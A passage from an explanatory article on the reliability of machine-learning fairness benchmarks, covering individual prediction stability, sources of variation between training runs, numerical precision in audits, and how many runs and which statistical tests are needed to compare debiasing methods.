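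Cooper and colleagues then had the 101 models vote, abstaining when self-consistency was below 0.75. On Adult, this cut the gap in false negative rate from 6.3 to 4.1 percentage points among people who got a decision. The error rate for those who didn't would have been close to 40%, compared with 17% for single models overall. On COMPAS, the same rule would have left almost half the defendants without a decision.

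They conclude that most fairness benchmarks are close to fair before any intervention, once arbitrariness is taken into account, but their baseline gaps compare error rates averaged over all the models, so gaps in opposite directions cancel. On COMPAS with logistic regression, the averaged gap in false positive rate was only 2.1 points, but the individual models had very different error rates for each group. A court that uses one of these models could still have a large gap.

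### Do interventions make decisions less stable?

*Different Horses for Different Courses* (Ganesh, Gohar et al., 2024) reports ambiguity for an ordinary model and seven in-processing interventions on ten datasets. The table shows five of these datasets.

| Dataset | Baseline | Lowest of seven interventions | Highest of seven interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Adult | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
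| ACSIncome | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| German Credit | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| COMPAS | 0.93 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

On Adult, every intervention made decisions less stable. On COMPAS, hardly anyone got the same decision from every model even without an intervention, so ambiguity cannot distinguish the methods there. Adversarial debiasing, which trains the model against a second model that predicts the sensitive attribute, had the highest ambiguity on six of the ten datasets. The prejudice remover had lower ambiguity than the baseline on ACSMobility (0.20 versus 0.26), but on ACSIncome its ambiguity was 0.75, almost three times the baseline's.

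Some of the increase may come from the experimental design. Ganesh and colleagues ran each intervention with three values of its control parameter, while the baseline has no such parameter. If models trained with different values were pooled in one set, the differences between them would reflect both retraining and the change in fairness setting. A benchmark should compare stability at one fixed setting.

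### The case for reporting stability, and a reply

A decision that depends on chance in one training run is hard to justify to the person it affects, and some groups may be affected more than others. George, Needell and Ustun (2025), in *Observational Multiplicity*, measured how much individual predictions could change with different training labels, and found that the effect was often larger for certain groups. A benchmark that reports only group gaps would not show this difference, and might give the top rank to an intervention that closes a gap by making decisions more random.

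Some disagreement between similarly accurate models may be unavoidable when outcomes are hard to predict, but it need not be severe. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied a tool used in Catalan prisons. They built 78 similarly accurate models and tested them on 1,881 releases from 2019. Two models chosen at random agreed 91% of the time, and nearly 70% of people got the same prediction from all 78. Most disagreements concerned people close to the decision threshold.

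Singh and Castillo also derived the lowest agreement that is mathematically possible. For K models with an average error rate L, let μ = KL and let δ be the fractional part of μ. Then

mean SC ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2].

If 78 models were each wrong about 30% of the people, agreement could be as low as 57%. Real models agree more because they tend to make the same mistakes. But Singh and Castillo selected models with small error gaps and required each risk factor to affect predictions in a sensible direction. These criteria probably also made the models more alike, so their 91% agreement is not evidence that ordinary retraining is equally stable.

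Multiplicity can be useful, since a developer can choose the fairest of several equally accurate models. Ganesh (2023), in *An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, trained 65 models to classify gender in UTKFace photographs. Overall accuracy varied only from 92.05% to 93.17%, but accuracy for older Asian people ranged from 88.46% to 98.08%. Those two percentages are consistent with 46 and 51 correct classifications in a group of just 52 photographs, so the best and worst models for this group may differ by only five photographs.

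The Catalan study shows why a developer should confirm such a choice on new data. Singh and Castillo searched for models with smaller gaps, then gave each person the lowest risk score that any selected model produced. On the training data, the largest gap in false positive rate was 14.2 points with this procedure and 30.1 with ordinary models. On the 2019 releases, the false positive gap was 0.5 points with the procedure and only 2.5 with ordinary models, and the gap in false negative rate was 5.9 points with both.

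### Which individual measures belong in a benchmark

Self-consistency is the easiest metric to defend because it doesn't require a measure of distance between people, a causal model, or labels. A benchmark should report average self-consistency for each group beside accuracy and selection rate, since a model that rejects nearly everyone will look stable. Measuring self-consistency also requires testing several models on the same people. If every run uses a new split, few people appear in all the test sets, so it is better to train several models within each split, as Cooper and colleagues did.

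A benchmark can reasonably report nearest-neighbor consistency as a secondary measure if it publishes the distance metric and people who know the task have justified that metric. A flip test can check whether a model uses a legally prohibited attribute, but benchmarks should not use it to rank interventions. Counterfactual fairness is best suited to synthetic data, because the researchers who wrote the generating program know the causes. Benchmarks should not label the generalized entropy index a measure of individual fairness, and the confusion table for each group is more informative.

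## Why the same method gives different fairness scores on different runs

Retraining a model can change its group scores as well as its decisions about individuals. The variation between runs has at least seven sources. Researchers often attribute it to "the seed", but a seed controls only some of these sources.

| Source | What varies | Does a seed fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Test sample | Which people from the wider population are in the data at all | No |
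| Split | Which of those people go into the training, validation and test parts | Yes, if the code uses the seed for the split |
| Initial weights | The random numbers from which a neural network starts | Yes |
| Data order | The order in which the network sees the training examples | Yes |
| Dropout | Which parts of the network the training program switches off at random in each step | Yes |
| Software and hardware | The order in which parallel processors add numbers | No |
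| Prediction arithmetic | How coarsely the computer rounds when the finished model scores people | No |

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total, because it rounds after each step. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can differ from run to run, and small differences can grow over long training.

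"Seed" also means different things in different experiments. Zhao and Ng repeated some of their experiments with five seeds, each of which set both the initial weights and the split, so their standard deviations mix training variance with sampling variance. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) studied how language models respond to signs of a user's race. The models were already trained, so the seeds affected only how they generated answers. OpenAI provides no seed setting for GPT-5.2, so the researchers repeated identical requests instead. The answers varied 5 to 18 times less between these repeats than between different ways of signaling race. The repeats help show how much one trained model's answers vary, but not how much retraining would change them.

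Reseeding also leaves out the effect of which people are in the training data. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* includes that effect by randomly resampling the data, as in the self-consistency experiments above.

### Sampling error in the bank's gap

In the earlier example of 1,000 loan applicants, the model approved 80% of the 400 people in group A who would repay and 70% of the 60 in group B. Even if the bank never retrained the model, other applicants would give different rates. The standard error of the gap is

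√[0.8 × 0.2 / 400 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 60] = √(0.0004 + 0.0035) ≈ 0.062,

or 6.2 percentage points. The 95% interval for the 10-point gap therefore runs from about −2 to 22 points. The data are compatible with no gap at all and with one twice as large as the bank measured.

Group B accounts for 90% of the variance (0.0035 of 0.0039). Testing four times as many repayers from group A would lower the standard error only slightly, to 6.0 points, while testing four times as many from group B would lower it to 3.6. Enlarging the test set therefore helps little if the extra people come from the larger group.

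For metrics without a simple formula, researchers can use the bootstrap. They draw people from the test set with replacement, recalculate the gap, repeat this a thousand times or more, and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The model stays the same throughout, so the interval doesn't include variation from training.

*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports such intervals for a model that predicts which students at an Ontario college will complete their programs. The test set has 42,138 students, but only 42 are in a category that combines non-binary students with those whose gender is unknown. The true positive rate for this category was 66.7%, with an interval from 43% to 88%. The published rates are consistent with 12 correct predictions among 18 students who succeeded. Three of the six interventions raised the rate to 72.2%, or 13 of 18, a net gain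 of one correct prediction.

Repeated random splits change who is in the test set, but everyone still comes from the same dataset. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) object in *Whence Is A Model Fair?* that a random test set inherits the biases of its source dataset, which future applicants may not share. On the Adult dataset, they measured an equal opportunity difference of 3 percentage points on a matched subset of the test set, but 23 and 26 points on subsets chosen in two other ways. These are differences between populations rather than random error, and no number of random splits would reveal them.

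### Different models from identical runs

Qian and colleagues measured how much fairness scores vary when the seed stays the same. They ran each of 27 techniques (22 debiasing methods and five baselines) 16 times with identical data, initial weights and data order. Any difference between a technique's 16 models therefore had to come from the software's parallel calculations and rounding.

Software nondeterminism can be a serious problem or a negligible one, depending on the task and method. For one debiasing method on CelebA, the demographic parity difference ranged from 27.3% to 39.9% across runs, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. This 12.6-point spread was the largest for a model's overall score among 189 combinations of technique and metric, so it is not typical. For the baseline on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the same metric varied by less than 0.1 points.

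Some of the differences between runs would have changed a conclusion. On a version of disparate impact where zero is perfectly fair, one method scored 17.9% in one run and 20.4% in another. Under a 20% limit, which Qian and colleagues say a US legal case has used, only the first model would pass.

Comparing single runs could also make the less fair method look fairer. Gradient reversal is a debiasing method that trains a network to make group membership hard to recover from its internal representation. In one run it had a bias amplification of 6.1%, compared with 7.8% in a run of the baseline, but over all 16 runs it averaged 8.7% and the baseline 7.4%. A rank test gave a *p*-value of 0.0011, so the difference in averages is unlikely to be due to chance variation between runs. In 14 of the 154 comparisons between a debiasing method and its baseline, the method was less fair on average, but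 a lucky pair of runs would have made it look fairer.

These averages still come from a single seed. Sixteen more runs with another seed might give different averages for both methods, and the size of that difference cannot be estimated from this experiment.

### Data order and under-represented groups

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, separated the effect of initial weights from that of data order. They trained a small neural network on ACSIncome for 300 epochs (passes through the training data), reshuffling the data for each epoch. They did this 50 times varying both the initial weights and the data order, 50 times varying only the initial weights, and 50 times varying only the data order. Every run used the same data split. They measured unfairness as the average of the gaps between women and men in true and false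 positive rate.

Changing only the data order produced about as much variation in fairness scores as changing both the data order and the initial weights. Changing only the initial weights produced far less. Fairness scores rose and fell together from epoch to epoch when runs shared a data order, with an average correlation of 0.94. The correlation was 0.04 for runs that shared initial weights but not data order. Ganesh and colleagues found the same pattern on ACSEmployment and CelebA.

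Fairness scores seem to vary between runs because the examples a network saw most recently strongly affect its fairness. When the researchers took networks with different training histories and trained them further on the same sequence of examples, the networks' fairness scores soon converged. The researchers also arranged one extra epoch so that its last part contained equal numbers of high-income and low-income women, which made an ordinary model about as fair as established debiasing methods did. When that part instead contained one high-income woman for every three low-income women, the model became less fair than before. Overall performance changed little in either case.

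Predictions were least stable for small groups. Women with high incomes were the rarest combination of group and label in the training data, and the share of them whose prediction changed at least once between epochs 100 and 300 was almost twice that of any other combination. The true positive rate for women is calculated only from women with high incomes, so it is uncertain both because the test set contains few of them and because the model's predictions for them are less stable.

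If the examples a model saw most recently strongly affect its fairness score, the score should vary about as much across epochs of one run as across separate runs. Ganesh and colleagues therefore propose measuring variation across epochs instead of retraining. They compared the fairness scores from 200 runs with those from epochs 100 to 300 of a single run, and the two cumulative distributions never differed by more than 0.07. Evaluating 50 epochs of one run takes about a fiftieth of the computing needed for 50 runs.

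The substitute requires many epochs after accuracy has settled, so it cannot help with a large model trained for only one epoch. It also leaves out variation from the data split. Benchmark designers should check it against several full reruns of each intervention before relying on it, because data order may affect an intervention differently from the baseline.

Other research disagrees about which source of randomness matters most. Keller Jordan, in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, cites two studies in which initial weights affected predictions more than data order did, and one, by Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, that found the opposite. A fourth study found that changing a single bit in the starting weights caused as much variation as changing all the sources of randomness at once. Jordan reproduced this, although the result depended on the length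 of training. If any small disturbance can lead to a different model, the effects of the separate sources do not add up to the total variation. This would also explain how rounding alone had such large effects in the experiments by Qian and colleagues. A benchmark meant to measure total training variance should vary all the sources together, regardless of which matters most.

### A seed compared with a design choice

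Whether variation between runs matters depends on the size of the effect researchers want to detect. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) compared the effect of the seed with that of a design choice in the speech recognition model Granite-Speech-2B, namely how strongly it compresses audio before turning it into text. They trained parts of the model on 460 hours of audiobook recordings at five compression levels, using six seeds at the standard level. All runs started from the same weights, so the seed could affect the results only through data order and dropout.

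Word error rate measures how many words the model gets wrong. For their main metric, Ginjala and colleagues took the gap between the ethnic groups with the highest and lowest word error rates and divided it by the overall rate. They chose this metric before seeing any results.

To measure how much of the variation came from the compression level and how much from the seed, they trained nine models, one for each combination of three compression levels and three seeds.

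| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low compression | 6 | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Medium compression | 7 | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| High compression | 8 | 11 | 14 | 11 |
| Average | 7 | 10 | 13 | 10 |

The squared differences between the nine gaps and the overall average of 10 add up to 60. Replacing each gap with the average for its seed gives a sum of 54, so the seed accounts for 90% of the variation. Replacing each gap with the average for its compression setting instead gives 6, or 10%.

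In the real experiment, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the ethnicity gap and compression for 8.3%. When the researchers randomly shuffled the seed labels within each compression level, a seed effect this large was rare (*p* = 0.009). The remaining 6.4% could be noise, or it could mean that the seed matters more at some compression levels than at others. There is no way to tell which with only one run per combination of seed and compression level.

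For other attributes, compression mattered more than the seed. It accounted for 87.5% of the variation in the gender gap and 90.8% in the age gap, while the seed accounted for 9.4% and 4.9%. These shares also depend on how far apart the compression levels are. In the invented table, if the effect of compression were three times as large, compression and the seed would each account for half. The 85.3% is therefore a comparison with one particular design choice, based on three seeds, and not a general estimate of how much seeds matter.

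Ordinary validation would not have exposed the problem. The six models' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on new audiobook recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different speech dataset. The seed with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice. For Black speakers, the group with the highest error rates, results varied by 4.68 points between seeds, while a bootstrap interval for one run was only 1.76 points wide. Reporting only that run and its interval would have made the result look much more certain than it was.

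Ginjala and colleagues then checked several explanations. When they switched off dropout, the standard deviation of the ethnicity gap across seeds was still 78% of its original value, which fits the earlier finding about data order. They could not rule out that rounding also contributed, because they had not forced the software to calculate in a fixed order.

More training data reduced the effect of the seed, but not consistently. Variation between seeds rose by 37% when the data increased from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings. With 460 hours, the seed caused more variation than compression in 23 of 30 combinations of attribute and metric. With 960 hours, which included more varied recordings, this was true in only 6. The variety of the data may matter as well as the amount, but a separate test of this was inconclusive.

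The ratio of the highest to the lowest error rate among accent groups was misleading because it mostly reflected how well each model transcribed everyone. It varied 7.26 times as much between seeds as between compression levels, the largest effect in the study, but its correlation with the overall error rate was 0.94, and only 4% of its variance between seeds remained after an adjustment for overall accuracy. For the ethnicity gap, the correlation was 0.31, and 81% of the variance remained.

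### Real differences or luck on one test set

Two models can score differently on a test set even if they would perform equally well on new people. Suppose that, of the 60 repayers in group B, every run produces a model that approves the same 36 and refuses the same 12. The other 12 are borderline, and each has a 50% chance of approval in any run, so the average true positive rate across runs is 70%.

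If the 12 borderline decisions are independent, like coin tosses, the standard deviation between runs is √(12 × 0.25) / 60, or 2.9 percentage points. With four times as many repayers in the same proportions, it falls to 1.4 points. But if the borderline applicants are alike, so that each model approves either all or none of them, the standard deviation is 10 points however many people the bank tests, because the models treat this kind of applicant differently.

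Jordan argues that independent errors explain most of the variation in accuracy between ordinary image classifiers. After long training, the standard deviation of test accuracy between runs was 0.149 percentage points, and a simulation with independent errors gave 0.145. Jordan estimated that accuracy on the whole population of images varied by only 0.033 points. For a model with two classes, Jordan also derived a simple approximation:

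variance between runs ≈ error rate / (2 × number of test examples).

For a model with an error rate of 15%, tested on 1,000 people, one formula predicts that measured accuracy will have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points between runs, even without any real difference in quality. The formula assumes that true accuracy hardly varies and that the models are well calibrated as a set. For example, among images that 30% of the models classify as cats, about 30% should be cats. Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class tasks, and its predictions were very close to the measured values.

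Small group sizes could explain part of the instability in fairness research. In Ganesh's face classification experiments, accuracy for Asian people varied over a range of 3.24 points, compared with 1.12 points for everyone, and the seed affected accuracy for Asian people more than any other training choice did. Asian people make up roughly a seventh of the photographs in UTKFace. If errors were independent, accuracy for a group of that size would vary √7, or about 2.6, times as much as accuracy for the whole test set. Most of the nearly threefold difference may therefore come from the size of the group.

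But Jordan studied accuracy, and the fairness gap can change even when accuracy is stable. If one run makes fewer errors for women and more for men, the overall error rate can stay the same. The data-order experiments produced shifts of this kind on purpose. Repeating Jordan's comparison of two portions of test data, but measuring fairness gaps instead of accuracy, would test directly whether the models differ. If runs with a large gap on one portion also have a large gap on the other, the differences between the models are real.

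Jordan's conclusion also has two exceptions. When the language model BERT-Large was trained further on a small task, its estimated true accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.08 points between runs, ten times that of the smaller BERT-Base. True accuracy also varied more when the test data differed from the training data. Image classifiers trained on photographs had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 points on sketches.

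The speech experiment looks like a case of this second exception. Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their accent test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings and balanced its groups. The bootstrap interval became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds fell only from 1.273 to 1.219. Independent errors should have averaged out, so the models must have differed in how they handled this speech. However, the test used the accent ratio that mostly tracked accuracy, so it is better evidence of real differences in overall performance than in fairness. They did not enlarge the test set for the ethnicity gap.

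These results suggest that when a benchmark has a small test group, much of the variation between runs is probably due to chance on that test set. Real differences between models are more likely when the test data come from a different source than the training data.

### Methods that hardly vary

Some pipelines give almost the same fairness scores every time. When McConvey and colleagues reran one of their six interventions with 20 seeds, every group rate for gender and residency stayed the same. The only measurable change was among 778 students of unknown age, whose false positive rate varied by half a percentage point.

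The results were stable because the seed affected only an auxiliary logistic regression, whose training normally leads to one best solution. The researchers never retrained the main model that predicts student success. For gender, the intervention changed no predictions, so there was nothing to vary. The result is good evidence that this post-processing step is repeatable, but it does not show how much the whole system would vary if the college retrained it.

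Low variance between runs does not make a method suitable, because a method can make the same mistake every time. In all 20 runs, the intervention treated the smallest group as disadvantaged and so changed predictions only for international students, whom the model already predicted to succeed more often than domestic students. Their false positive rate rose from 56% to 77%, which means more struggling students would miss out on support.

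*Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) also reports a stable result, this time with actual retraining. The researchers trained a language model further on two datasets, using three seeds for each, and measured how its internal representations of social groups shifted. The standard deviation between runs was 0.003 on both datasets. Three runs is a small sample, and representations can be stable even when decisions near a threshold are not. Still, the result is a reason to measure each metric's variation instead of assuming that all fairness scores are unstable.

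### When only the arithmetic changes

Scores can also change after training if the model runs on different hardware or with less precise arithmetic. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept the models, thresholds and test records fixed and changed how the computer calculated the scores. A decision can flip only if the calculation error is at least as large as the distance between the score and the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, an error of 0.00002 could lead to a loan denial for an applicant at 0.50001, but not for one at 0.51.

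A language model with four billion parameters predicted income, employment, mortgage approval and hospital readmission. It made the same 204,204 decisions in strict 32-bit arithmetic as in the more precise 64-bit arithmetic. TF32, a faster mode that rounds more coarsely, changed 41 decisions on one graphics processor and 39 on another.

These purely arithmetical changes did not alter the result of any test that Zhang and Chu had specified in advance, such as whether a gap was within 5 percentage points or was statistically significant. Those tests counted every person equally. When the researchers later weighted people to represent the population of California, one gap moved from 4.999 points to 5.01 and 5.03, just over the 5-point limit.

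Companies often run models at lower precision to save time and memory, and may also round the weights or use different software. These changes had larger effects. A model with 24 billion parameters selected 45% of people in the employment task under strict 32-bit arithmetic, with a gap of 5.7 points between men and women. An 8-bit version selected 54%, and its gap of 4.2 points passed the 5-point test. It passed mainly because it selected more people. When Zhang and Chu made it select the same number as the strict version, its gap was 5.4 points and it failed.

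When Zhang and Chu retrained a small neural network with a new seed, 3.4% to 8.0% of its decisions changed, depending on the task. Fairness gaps moved by up to 5.9 points, compared with at most 0.2 points when only the arithmetic changed. Six of 60 verdicts changed, all of them about statistical significance or equivalence and none about passing the 5-point limit. This exploratory check used only one new seed, so another could give somewhat different figures.

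For audits of a finished model, Zhang and Chu propose a six-step protocol:

1. Before scoring anyone, the auditor lists the acceptable combinations of hardware, software and precision, including the one in actual use and a high-precision reference. The auditor also fixes the groups and tests.
2. The auditor checks that each run really uses the listed settings.
3. The auditor scores the same model at least twice under each combination.
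4. The auditor counts the changed decisions and records the range of every fairness score across all runs.
5. The auditor calls a verdict numerically robust only if every run gives the same answer, and reports separately whether sampling error leaves the verdict open.
6. If a verdict depends on the arithmetic, the auditor judges the exact combination in use or narrows the list.

The auditor makes the list because a company could otherwise choose the arithmetic under which its model passes. The protocol can be slow. On one type of processor, strict 32-bit arithmetic took more than four times as long as TF32. The protocol is also hard to apply when a model runs only on a company's servers, because outsiders cannot check the settings.

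A benchmark of debiasing methods seldom needs all six steps, since training variance is usually much larger than the variation they remove. Researchers should use the same hardware, software and precision for every method and publish those settings. If a result falls close to a pass mark, they can rescore the saved models at higher precision without retraining.

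## What three, five or ten runs can show

A researcher trains a fairness intervention and a baseline three times each. The average gap between groups is 4 percentage points smaller with the intervention, and the standard deviation of the gap across runs is 3 points for each method. Three runs per method are too few to show that the intervention works, but ten might be enough, depending on what changed between the runs and how many other comparisons the researcher made.

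### Three meanings of "plus or minus"

If three runs of one method give gaps of 5, 8 and 11 points, a table may correctly report the result as 8 ± 3 (standard deviation), 8 ± 1.7 (standard error) or 8 ± 7.5 (95% confidence interval).

The 3 is the standard deviation, which describes how far single runs typically lie from their mean:

s = √[Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)² / (R − 1)],

where R is the number of runs, xᵢ the score of run i and x̄ the mean score. Extra runs make this estimate more reliable, but not systematically smaller. The 1.7 is the standard error, s/√R, which describes how far an average of three runs typically lies from the average of infinitely many. The 7.5 is half the width of the 95% confidence interval. It equals the standard error times a factor that allows for the poor estimate of the standard deviation: 4.30 with three runs, 2.78 with five and 2.26 with ten. If researchers repeated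 the whole experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true mean.

Papers use ± for different quantities. *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) uses it for the standard deviation over three seeds and warns that this is not a significance test, while *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) uses it for a standard error. Some software calculates the standard deviation by dividing by R, the number of runs, instead of R − 1. With three runs, this turns a standard deviation of 3 into 2.4, a difference that *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026) reports as a factor of 1.22.

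Readers often check whether the ranges of two methods overlap, but what an overlap means depends on what the ranges show. Suppose two methods have three runs each and equal standard deviations, and their ranges just touch. The *p*-value for the difference is 0.23 if the ranges show standard errors, 0.07 if they show standard deviations and 0.004 if they show 95% intervals. Calculating an interval for the difference itself is safer.

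### How many runs a comparison needs

For independent runs, the standard error of the difference between two averages is √(s_A²/R + s_B²/R). With three runs per method, that is 3 × √(2/3), or 2.4 points. The multiplier is 2.78 because the noise is estimated from both methods' runs, so the interval is 4 ± 6.8 points. The table repeats this calculation for more runs, assuming normally distributed scores.

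| Runs per method | 95% interval for the difference | Chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.8 to 10.8 | 24% | 0.5 to 6.3 |
| 5 | −0.4 to 8.4 | 46% | 0.6 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 1.2 to 6.8 | 80% | 0.7 to 1.8 |

With three runs, the data are compatible with an intervention that widens the gap by almost 3 points. Three tightly clustered scores are weak evidence that a method is stable, because the true standard deviation could be six times the one in the table (last column).

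The chance of detecting a real difference is the power of the experiment. Researchers usually aim for 80%, and a short derivation gives the number of runs. With many runs, a difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the measured difference to pass that mark 80% of the time, the true difference δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. If each method has a standard deviation of σ, then δ = 2.80 × σ√(2/R), and so

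R = 15.7 σ² / δ².

For σ = 3 and δ = 4, the formula gives 8.8, or nine runs per method. The exact calculation gives ten, because the formula treats σ as known. Halving δ to 2 points quadruples the number of runs needed.

Some published tables contain only one run per method. The difference between two single runs of the same method has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, so it exceeds 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ, only 5% of the time. If σ is 3 points, two single runs have to differ by more than 8.3 points before retraining alone becomes an unlikely explanation.

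Ginjala and colleagues used the variation in their speech recognition experiment to calculate a seed budget of this kind. The ratio of the highest to the lowest error rate among ethnic groups had a standard deviation of 0.278 between seeds. Detecting a true difference of 0.5 requires 15.7 × 0.278² / 0.5² = 4.9 runs, which matches the five seeds in their budget. For accent groups, the standard deviation was 1.219 and the formula gives 93.3 runs, which matches their 94. Their thresholds for single runs, 0.77 and 3.38, are also 2.77 times the standard deviations.

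They warn that the budget is accurate only to an order of magnitude, because each standard deviation comes from six runs. The warning is justified, since the true requirement could be anywhere from two to almost 30 seeds in the first case, and from about 35 to more than 500 in the second. Ginjala and colleagues describe the 94 seeds as "more than anyone will train". With 960 hours of training data instead of 460, the requirement in the first case fell from five seeds to one, so a budget from one setting does not carry over to another.

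A benchmark designer needs a pilot. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests using about ten seeds and deciding on the smallest improvement worth detecting. The designer should also finalize the list of seeds before the main runs start. The plan for *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of game-playing agents, named three pilot seeds and a rule for generating 27 more. Researchers who keep adding seeds until a difference becomes significant will too often find differences that do not exist.

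### Pairing runs by split and seed

Researchers can reduce the noise by giving both methods the same conditions. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) describes the procedure: for each seed, train both methods under that seed, record the difference between their scores, and analyze only the differences. The variance of a difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

so pairing helps if the two methods tend to do well or badly together. If the scores have a correlation of 0.8, five pairs give an interval of 4 ± 2.4 points, compared with 4 ± 4.4 for five independent runs of each method.

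Bouthillier and colleagues recommend pairing when in doubt, because it should do no harm. Pairing should not increase the standard error, but it can widen the interval when there are few runs, because five differences contain less information about the noise than ten separate scores. If the correlation is zero, pairing widens the interval from ±4.4 to ±5.3 with five pairs, and from ±6.8 to ±10.5 with three.

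Sharing a test split usually correlates two methods' scores, because a test set with many hard cases hurts both, but sharing a seed may not. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) compares a debiasing method with a baseline, using a language model trained to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a court case involves. Both methods were run on the same five seeds and the same 1,000 test cases. The debiasing method's F1 score differed from the baseline's by +0.014, −0.026, −0.028, −0.008 and −0.024. The standard deviation of these differences is 0.018, which is what independent runs would have given, so sharing seeds removed no noise. A single run could also have been misleading, because the debiasing method beat the baseline on the first seed but scored 0.014 lower on average.

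*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) reports a similar result for two ways of training an image model. The correlation between the methods' scores was 0.878 for runs with the same seed and 0.876 for runs with different seeds. An intervention changes the loss, so two runs that start from the same random numbers probably soon diverge. Benchmark designers should always pair runs by split, but should not count on a gain from pairing by seed alone.

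### Splits that share people

When researchers split one dataset at random ten times, with 30% for testing, any two training sets have about 70% of their members in common, and any two test sets about 30%. The ten scores are therefore not independent. If each has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average over J splits is

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/J].

More splits shrink the second part but not the first. The usual formula, s²/J, leaves out the first part. Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, replace it with

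(1/J + n_test/n_train) s²,

where s is the standard deviation of the differences between the methods, and n_test and n_train are the sizes of the two parts. In the example, ten pairs of otherwise unrelated scores would appear to give an interval of 4 ± 3.0 points. With the correction it is 4 ± 7.0, and even an unlimited number of splits would leave it at 4 ± 5.4.

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) works through a case with 50 splits, each holding out a tenth of the data for testing. The average difference is 0.025, with a standard deviation of 0.040. An ordinary paired *t*-test gives *p* = 0.000055, while the corrected test gives *p* = 0.091. The ordinary test can produce implausibly small *p*-values. In *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026), which compares models of brain scans, the uncorrected values ranged from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵⁶.

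The correction is an approximation. Nadeau and Bengio assume that the correlation equals the share of the data used for testing, which they acknowledge can be too high or too low. If this were right for a 20% test share, repeated splitting could never cut the variance to less than a fifth of that of a single split. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, found larger gains on real data, where 20 splits reduced the noise from testing as much as a test set up to about 11 times larger would have. The corrected test may therefore be too conservative for some algorithms. But Eve and colleagues studied overall prediction error, and the gain may not be the same for a gap that depends on 60 people.

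Splitting a large dataset avoids this problem. ACSIncome has more than 1.6 million records, so a researcher could divide it into ten separate datasets of more than 160,000 people and train and test once on each. The scores would be independent, and the ordinary test would be valid. *Beyond Differences* (2026) uses the ordinary test for synthetic data because every seed draws a fresh sample.

### Resampling people and runs together

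A bootstrap over test people leaves out the variation between runs, and a bootstrap over runs leaves out the variation between test sets. A claim that a method reduces disparity in general has to allow for both. Sellam and colleagues devised the Multi-Bootstrap for this purpose:

1. Draw runs at random with replacement, as many as each method has. If the runs form pairs, draw the same pairs for both methods.
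2. Draw test people with replacement, and use the same people for every run.
3. Calculate the metric for each drawn run on the drawn people, average over the runs, and subtract one method's average from the other's.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval, and the share of differences with the wrong sign is a one-sided *p*-value.

For a fairness gap, it makes sense to draw people separately within each group, so that a small group keeps its size. The method also needs more than a few runs. With three runs, one draw in nine consists of the same run three times, and the intervals are too narrow.

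Sellam and colleagues applied the method to gender bias in BERT. Their bias score is the correlation, across 60 occupations, between how strongly a model links an occupation to one gender and the real gender balance in that occupation. Extra training on sentences with swapped pronouns lowered the average score over 25 pairs of models from 0.423 to 0.261 (*p* = 0.001). The original models' scores ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, so comparing one original with one unrelated treated model could have shown a large decrease, little change or an increase.

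They then tested whether training 25 new models from scratch on such sentences works better than the extra training. The new models had an average score of 0.192, compared with 0.256 for the extra training. The *p*-value was 0.005 when resampling only the models, 0.053 when resampling only the occupations, and 0.132 when resampling both. Considering only the variation between seeds would therefore have suggested a clear improvement.

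A designer can calculate whether more runs or a larger test set would make a result more precise. Suppose the sampling of people for the test set contributes a standard error of 6 points to a method's average gap, and training contributes a standard deviation of 3 points. One run then has a total standard error of √(36 + 9), or 6.7 points. Averaging ten runs lowers it to 6.1, while quadrupling the test set lowers it to 4.2 with a single run.

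### The best run is not a typical run

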